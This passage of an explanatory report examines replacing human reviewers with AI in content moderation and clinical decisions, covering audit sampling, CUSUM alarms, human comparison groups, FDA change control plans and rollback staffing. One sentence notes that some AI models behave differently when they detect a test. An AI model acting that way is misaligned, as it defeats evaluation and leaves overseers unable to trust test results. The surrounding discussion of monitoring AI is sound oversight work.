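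*Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that AI was doing half of Meta's content review by June 2026. *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (heise, 2026), which summarises a *Financial Times* report, says Meta wants AI to handle 90% of moderation tasks for certain types of content by the end of the year, a somewhat narrower goal than the one in Hutchinson's headline.

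TikTok also put hundreds of moderation jobs in the UK at risk in August 2025, as it moved work to other offices and relied more on AI.

Meta has set a good condition for each handover. In *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026), the company promises to compare the AI's decisions with those of its most experienced reviewers, and to deploy the AI only once it has consistently done better than current methods. This comparison avoids the masking effect if Meta scores the AI's decisions before anybody corrects them.

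The published evidence is thin, though. In Meta's internal tests, LLMs made 13% fewer errors than people on average and found 10% more violations, according to heise. If people got 4% of decisions wrong, the LLMs would get about 3.5% wrong. But an average can hide much worse results in one language or type of content. Some AI models also behave differently when they detect a test, so good results may not carry over to real use. People inside Meta told the *Financial Times* that the rollout was too fast, that LLMs had blocked harmless posts, and that the company lacked adequate measures of performance. Meta rejects this criticism.

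### Users learn to evade a fixed model

Rule-breakers adapt to how a platform enforces its rules. Suppose a scammer wants to post an advertisement 1,000 times. If different reviewers look at each copy and each catches 90%, about 100 copies get through. If one AI catches 90% of possible versions of the advertisement, the scammer can try different versions until one passes, which takes about ten attempts on average. All 1,000 copies of that version will then get through unless the platform changes the AI first.

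After Instagram restricted searches for hashtags that promote eating disorders, users switched to misspelled versions of the tags. In *#thyghgapp* (2016), Stevie Chancellor and colleagues studied 2.5 million posts and found that the misspellings became more complex over time. Posts with the misspelled tags attracted 15 to 30% more participation and support, and their content was more toxic.

That study concerned a list of banned words, which is much easier to evade than an LLM that considers the whole post. Meta says its new AI systems can adapt quickly to code words, slang and the changing meanings of emoji, and gives this as a reason to use them. In one early test, AI found 5,000 scam attempts a day that no review team had caught. This is a reasonable argument that people aren't always better at spotting new tricks. But scammers had had little time to learn how the new systems work, so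 these results probably overstate how well a system will do after a year of use.

### One error, repeated everywhere

Two systems with the same average error rate can distribute their errors differently. Suppose users post 10,000 copies of a harmless cartoon. If many reviewers judge the copies independently, with a 4% chance of error on each copy, they remove about 400. A single AI with a 4% chance of misjudging the cartoon usually removes none, but when it is wrong, it removes all 10,000.

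In a case from Colombia, a person at Meta mistakenly added a cartoon about police violence to a bank of banned images, and the company's software then repeated the mistake by automatically removing matching posts. The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, reported in 2022 that 215 people had appealed and 98% of them had won. Despite these successful appeals, Meta left the cartoon in the bank until the Board took up the case.

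Software faults can spread just as widely. A bug in late 2025 more than doubled the number of wrongful removals for a very brief period, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026). A large team of reviewers would rarely all get worse on the same day unless the platform gave them a bad instruction.

Repeated errors are easier to correct, because the platform can fix the cause once and restore every affected post. The 400 scattered mistakes in the example would each need a separate correction. But somebody has to notice the repeated error first, and appeals are less likely to reveal it if the same AI decides them.

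### Fewer fresh human labels

When reviewers rule on a post, their decision also gives the platform a label it can use to train its AI and measure the AI's accuracy. Meta describes both uses in its report on Facebook. As AI takes over more decisions, people produce fewer labels, and a growing share of those labels comes from appeals.

Appeals are a poor sample because they mostly come from people who think the platform wrongly removed their posts. If a scammer invents a code word that the AI doesn't recognise, the AI leaves the posts up and no reviewer sees them. Unless a user reports one, the platform gets no label to teach the AI the new word. This is the selective labels problem again, with undetected harmful posts in place of refused borrowers.

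While its reviewers were away in 2020, Facebook gave priority to removing harmful posts and couldn't calculate the prevalence of nudity or graphic violence for the second quarter. Prevalence is the share of views that go to violating content, and Facebook normally estimates it by having people label samples.

Prevalence estimates also depend heavily on how people label the samples. In late 2025, the measured prevalence of nudity on Instagram rose by about half, from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11%. Meta attributed the rise to better training and procedures for the reviewers who label the samples.

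Meta has also begun using AI to help measure prevalence. In its next report, the company credited LLMs with reducing the prevalence of nudity on Facebook from 0.10–0.11% to 0.07–0.08%. The fall may be real, but some of it could be measurement error if similar models helped to label the samples, because a post they failed to recognise would both stay up and go uncounted. AI labelling evidently doesn't lower every figure, since the measured prevalence of graphic violence rose in the same report. Meta attributes that rise to real-world events.

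European users can also take disputes to outside bodies, which provide some independent human judgements. One of these, Appeals Centre Europe (*Transparency Report*, 2026), covers six platforms, including Facebook, TikTok and YouTube. More than three quarters of the decisions in its first report went against the platform, according to TechBuzz Ireland's *Appeals Centre Europe’s First Transparency Report Shines Light on Social Media Mistakes*. This share does not measure how often platforms make mistakes, because people choose which cases to bring, and the body also ruled for users when a platform failed to send it the content.

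### The case for fewer reviewers

Keeping people in moderation exposes them to harm. Reviewers may spend their days looking at violence and child abuse, and in 2020 Facebook agreed to pay $52 million to American moderators who said the work had damaged their mental health. Meta lists repetitive review of graphic content among the tasks that suit AI better. The harm to reviewers is a strong reason to automate, even if the AI is only about as accurate as people.

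AI can also be more consistent than human reviewers, who may disagree about the same joke or judge it differently at the end of a long shift. But consistency is valuable only when the decisions are right, because a consistent system repeats a single mistake on every copy of a post. AI can cover more languages too. Meta reports that its new systems work in languages spoken by 98% of people online, while its earlier systems covered about 80 languages. Without AI, users whose language had few or no reviewers may have had little moderation at all.

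A platform can keep most of these benefits without giving up human labels. In the earlier example, the AI makes about 30 million decisions a month. People could judge a random 10,000 of them, or one in 3,000, without seeing the AI's answers. If they measured an error rate of 4%, the 95% confidence interval would be about 3.6% to 4.4%, so the platform could easily tell that the AI was doing worse than the original 1%.

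## Watching the AI after the handover and taking decisions back

A large platform can measure its AI's error rate within a month by having people judge a small random sample. Most organisations make far fewer decisions, and the errors they most need to find are rare, so sampling takes them longer. Evidence from earlier stages can't replace this monitoring, because it comes from past cases, often from when people were still correcting the AI's mistakes. An organisation should treat full control as another stage that needs its own evidence, and keep a way to return decisions to people.

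### How long an audit takes to find an error

Suppose an AI makes one serious error per 1,000 decisions, and auditors read a random 10% of its decisions, the upper end of Utah's planned range. On average, the AI will make 1 / (0.001 × 0.1) = 10,000 decisions, including about ten serious errors, before an auditor even reads one of those errors.

The wait can be much longer than average. There is a 37% chance that the sample contains no serious error after 10,000 decisions, and a 5% chance that it contains none after 30,000, which takes 15 weeks at 2,000 decisions a week. Auditors may also miss errors in the decisions they read. If they miss a fifth, the average wait rises to 12,500 decisions.

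Finding one serious error doesn't show that anything has changed either, because an AI that still works as well as it did in its tests will occasionally make one. Auditing every decision would shorten the average wait to 1,000 decisions, but that would mean returning to full retrospective review.

### Where to look for errors

Random audits are one of four main ways to find errors after a handover, and each misses something different.

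| Method | What it finds best | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample | Common errors of any kind | Most rare errors |
| Sample chosen by risk | Serious errors of a known kind | Errors in cases that look safe |
| Complaints | Errors that hurt someone who notices and objects | Errors that benefit the person, and harm nobody connects to the decision |
| Outcome records | Harm that appears later, even if reviewers saw nothing wrong | Recent errors, and cases whose outcome nobody can observe |

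Sampling by risk can save a lot of work. Suppose an AI makes 10,000 decisions a month, including 10 serious errors, and 8 of those errors are among the 1,000 riskiest cases. Auditors who read 1,000 random cases find one serious error on average. If they read the 1,000 riskiest instead, they can find 8. But they would not notice if serious errors among the other 9,000 cases rose from 2 to 20.

A better plan is to read 800 of the riskiest cases and a random 200 of the rest. Auditors would then find about six serious errors a month and have some chance of noticing a large problem among the other cases. They have to analyse the two samples separately, because pooling them would give a rate of six serious errors per 1,000 cases, six times the true rate.

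Some organisations use a second AI, called an AI judge, to grade the first one's output and choose cases for people to review. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues, 2026) points out that a judge can't refer failures it doesn't recognise. It cites a test of a system that supports decisions about children's care. Judges asked only for a pass or fail passed 89–100% of the answers that physicians considered unsafe. People therefore still need to check a random sample of the cases a judge has passed, without seeing its verdict.

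Outcomes can take months to appear, as with loan defaults, so it sometimes helps to track an earlier outcome instead. *Monitoring performance of clinical artificial intelligence in health care* (Andersen, Birk-Korch and colleagues, 2024) describes a proposal to monitor a model that predicts death within 30 days by using deaths within five days. This gives results 25 days sooner, but it could miss a decline in the model's predictions for patients who die later.

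### A running alarm

An organisation can notice a gradual decline sooner if it adds up the evidence from successive audits instead of judging each one alone. A CUSUM chart, short for cumulative sum, does this with a running score:

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + xₜ − m − k)

Here xₜ is the number of errors that auditors find in week t, m is the usual number, and k is an allowance for ordinary variation. The score S starts at zero, and the alarm goes off when S reaches a threshold h. The score can't fall below zero, so a run of good weeks doesn't delay the alarm when performance later declines.

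Suppose auditors read 200 decisions a week and usually find errors in 2% of them, so m is 4. The organisation wants to detect a rise to 4%, or 8 errors a week, and sets k at 2, which is half the increase. Each week, the score changes by the number of errors minus 6. With h set at 5, six weeks might look like this:

| Week | Errors found | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0 |
| 2 | 7 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 0 |
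| 4 | 8 | 2 |
| 5 | 7 | 3 |
| 6 | 9 | 6 (alarm) |

A common rule for judging each week separately is to raise an alarm when errors reach three standard deviations above the usual number. That would take 10 errors in one week, so the rule would have missed this decline.

A higher threshold h gives fewer false alarms but slower detection. In this example, a threshold of 5 gives a false alarm about once every 190 weeks and detects a rise to 4% after about three weeks on average. A threshold of 3 detects it about a week sooner but gives a false alarm every 40 weeks. If the AI makes 2,000 decisions a week, the extra week of delay means about 40 more errors.

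The trade-off is much worse for rare errors. If the AI made one serious error per 1,000 decisions, these auditors would find one about every five weeks. A chart with a false alarm every 190 weeks would take roughly five months to detect a doubling of the error rate, and the AI would make about 90 serious errors in that time.

Experiments show the same trade-off between detecting shifts quickly and avoiding false alarms. *KAISEN* (2026) tested CUSUM thresholds in 48 runs with models that predict disease risk, introducing a shift partway through each run. The lowest threshold detected 41 of the 48 shifts, with an average delay of 1.5 batches of data, but gave false alarms in 11 runs. The highest gave false alarms in only 3 runs, but it detected 38 shifts and took 2.9 batches on average.

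A chart can also monitor the AI's inputs, which avoids waiting for the right answers to be established. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Data Drift Monitoring using Statistical Process Control*, Zamzmi, Nelson and colleagues (2024) simulated 100 chest X-ray cases a day and raised the share of unsuitable images from 0–1% to 3–5%. Their system detected the change within two days. However, Andersen and colleagues warn that changes in inputs are a very unreliable guide to changes in accuracy. An alarm about inputs is therefore a good reason to investigate, but usually not enough to justify a rollback.

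### Keeping some cases with people

When an AI's error rate rises, the organisation also needs to know whether people would do any better. If the rate has gone from 2% to 3% because cases have become harder, people might now get 4% wrong, and a rollback would make things worse. The organisation can check this by having people continue to decide a small random share of cases, with the AI running in shadow mode on the same cases.

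This comparison group is particularly useful when the AI's output changes the outcomes used to judge it. Suppose an AI flags 100 hospital patients as likely to deteriorate, and 60 of them would deteriorate without extra care. Nurses act on the flags and prevent 40 of the 60 cases. The records then show 20 correct warnings out of 100 instead of 60.

Retraining the AI on those records could make it worse, because it would learn that many of the patients who needed help were safe. In a comparison group whose nurses didn't see the flags, about 60% of flagged patients would still deteriorate. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* (El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues, 2026) describes a study which found that monitoring can avoid harmful retraining if it accounts for how the flags change patients' outcomes.

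Keeping a group of cases for people to decide takes staff time and adds errors. An organisation with 100,000 cases a month that keeps 2% for people needs staff to make 2,000 decisions. If people get 3% wrong and the AI gets 2% wrong, the group will have about 20 more errors a month than if the AI decided those cases.

It also takes a long time to produce a precise comparison. If experts check those 2,000 human decisions and 2,000 of the AI's, the 95% interval for the difference in error rates is about 1 percentage point either way. After a year, this narrows to about 0.3 points. The group is therefore more useful for interpreting a lasting change than for catching a sudden failure.

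If the AI is much more accurate than staff, it becomes hard to justify giving some people worse decisions by leaving their cases to staff. The organisation could let the AI decide those cases too, while staff record what they would have done. It could then still compare the AI's judgements with those of staff, but it could no longer observe what would have happened without the AI.

### When the AI changes

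All this evidence is about a particular version of the AI, and a new version starts without a record of its own.

Changing a language model's prompt, its written instructions, can matter as much as changing the model. Abou Mrad and colleagues cite an audit of AI systems that write medical notes, in which changing only the AI judge's prompt raised the share of suspected errors it confirmed from 9.3% to 79.0%. In another study they cite, a prompt reduced unsafe overconfidence by 24.7 percentage points, as measured by an AI judge, but cut correct diagnoses by 2 to 58 points, depending on the model.

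A new threshold also weakens the evidence, because it can give the same model harder cases than those in its record.

The earlier evidence still has some value if the organisation can compare the old version with the new one. If it runs both on 20,000 past cases and they differ on 100, their error rates across the 20,000 can't differ by more than half a percentage point. Experts then need to check only the 100 disagreements to see which version did better. If the new version passes, a canary release can test it on live cases. Past cases are a weaker test for agents, because an agent's actions affect what happens next.

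Developers can also tune each new version until it does well on the same test cases, but those cases are no longer an independent test once their results guide revisions. Abou Mrad and colleagues therefore recommend comparing versions on cases not used in development, with assessors who don't know which version they are judging. They would ask for more evidence when a change could cause serious harm, affect many patients or be hard to reverse.

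### The FDA's change control plans

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve some changes to medical AI in advance. Normally, a manufacturer has to apply again before it makes a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. But if its application includes a predetermined change control plan describing future changes, and the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again.

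FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) asks for three parts:

- a description of each planned change, such as retraining the AI on new data or accepting images from another make of scanner
- a protocol for developing, testing and releasing the changes, with pass marks set in advance
- an assessment of the benefits and risks, and of how the manufacturer will reduce the risks.

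The plan works like a promotion gate for new versions. The manufacturer can't use it to release a version that misses its pass mark, and the FDA can take legal action against a significant change that departs from it. The FDA also considers plans for automatic updates, but suggests clear limits on how far those updates can go.

A plan should contain only a few changes, each specific enough to test, and it must keep the device within its intended use. It could therefore cover an improved version of an AI that advises radiologists, but probably not letting that AI decide alone.

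The FDA issued the current final guidance in August 2025 (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*). Few manufacturers have used the option so far. Researchers found authorised plans for only 43 of 794 AI devices (5.4%) authorised from 2023 to 2025 (Eglovitch, 2026, *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*).

These plans work poorly for devices built on another company's general-purpose models. A manufacturer can't describe a change that its supplier hasn't announced, and may not even notice it. In August 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper on generative AI, seeking comment on how manufacturers should detect and evaluate such updates. According to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the options range from keeping internal records to getting the FDA's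 authorisation first, and include change control plans.

The paper also includes questions about contracts and technical controls. For example, a manufacturer could require notice of updates and the right to stay on a fixed version. That would give it time to test the new version, but only until the supplier retires the old one.

Lenz (2026) also notes in *Regulating a Moving Target* that existing rules require new checks when a manufacturer changes a device's design, but generative AI's performance may drift without a distinct change to trigger them. She adds that some of the monitoring ideas may need new legal powers.

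The consultation closed on 19 October 2026, and the paper doesn't change any policy. According to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), formal policy could take months or years.

The FDA also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty when approving a device in return for stronger monitoring afterwards. The trade is reasonable for systems that nobody can test exhaustively, but only if the monitoring happens.

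### What hospitals do in practice

Published evidence suggests that monitoring is often weak. Andersen and colleagues found 39 publications describing specific methods for monitoring clinical AI. Only 9 reported any test or use of the method in clinical practice. A third of the 39 were simulations, and another third were opinion papers or narrative reviews. The one official guideline they found gave limited advice and seemed to assume that hospitals can easily check whether the AI was right.

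The more recent review by El Arab and colleagues included 18 studies, most of them from high-income countries and many about radiology. Only a few monitored AI in live use. The useful examples tracked more than accuracy. One team monitored failures in sending images to the AI as well as errors in its results, and responded by changing the routing rules and replacing a model.

In 2024, 58.1% of US hospitals evaluated and monitored their machine learning models after introducing them, according to *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems*. But *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* reports that most of the hospitals that monitored their AI had no continuous way to detect drift.

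Interview studies report similar findings. Most institutions in *Managing a “responsibility vacuum” in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare* used ad hoc monitoring methods, and one informatics chief recalled starting with a yearly check because the hospital had been doing nothing. In *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology*, ten participants weren't monitoring their AI at all, though many of their projects were still in early validation.

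Much of this AI advises clinicians, who can catch some of its errors. An AI that decides alone needs better monitoring than these hospitals describe, so I think regulators should be wary of approving one based only on a promise to monitor it.

### What a working rollback needs

An alarm is useful only if the organisation can act on it. El Arab and colleagues found little direct evidence of how organisations adapt or retire models in routine use, so the case for the preparations below rests mainly on reasoning and arithmetic.

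The organisation has to set the triggers for taking decisions back in advance. One serious injury might be enough, as might a CUSUM alarm that a second audit confirms within a day. Abou Mrad and colleagues argue that poor clinical performance should trigger a rollback even if an AI judge's scores are improving. The organisation should also specify who or what takes over the decisions after each trigger. Restoring the AI's previous version is quick, but it helps only if an update caused the problem. If the cases have changed, the old version may be just as bad.

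Somebody on duty needs the authority to start the rollback without asking the managers whose budget depends on the AI. That person also needs enough staff who can still do the work, which is hard if the organisation has cut its team and the remaining people have lost skill.

Suppose 50 people used to decide 2,000 cases a day, or 40 each. After the handover, the organisation keeps 5 of them as auditors. If it suddenly has to take back the full queue, those 5 can decide 200 cases a day, and the backlog grows by 1,800 a day.

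Prior review would be faster than deciding from scratch. If a person can review four cases in the time it takes to decide one, the organisation has these options:

| Staff and task | Cases handled per day | Backlog after 20 working days |
|---|---|---|
| 5 people decide | 200 | 36,000 |
| 5 people review the AI's decisions | 800 | 24,000 |
| 13 people review the AI's decisions | 2,080 | None |
| 50 people decide | 2,000 | None |

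Review is least dependable when the AI is faulty and the organisation needs it most, because reviewers then have more errors to find and correct. In every option, the five auditors also stop auditing. The organisation could have them decide just the 200 riskiest cases and leave the rest to the AI, but only if it knows that the fault doesn't affect the rest.

If the organisation hires enough people to get back to 50 staff after 20 working days, they can keep up with new cases but can't clear the backlog of 36,000. With 60 staff, clearing it would take another 90 working days.

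A reserve of trained people is a better solution. Suppose the organisation can bring in outside help within five working days and tolerate a backlog of 5,000 cases. Until help arrives, it has to handle at least 1,000 cases a day, which takes 25 people. Besides the five auditors, it therefore needs 20 people in other jobs who can still decide cases.

If each of those 20 spends one working day in ten deciding cases, their practice takes the time of two full-time staff. Together they decide about 80 cases a day, or 4% of the total. If the organisation chooses those cases at random and hides the AI's answers, the cases can also serve as the human comparison group.

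Finally, the organisation should rehearse taking decisions back. It could switch the AI off for a day and measure how long people take to start, how many cases they decide and how many they get wrong. A rehearsal may reveal expired logins or staff who don't know the current rules. It may also show that each person now manages 30 cases a day instead of 40. The 25 people could then handle only 750 a day, and the backlog would reach 6,250 before help arrived. The organisation would need 34 people to keep the backlog within its limit.
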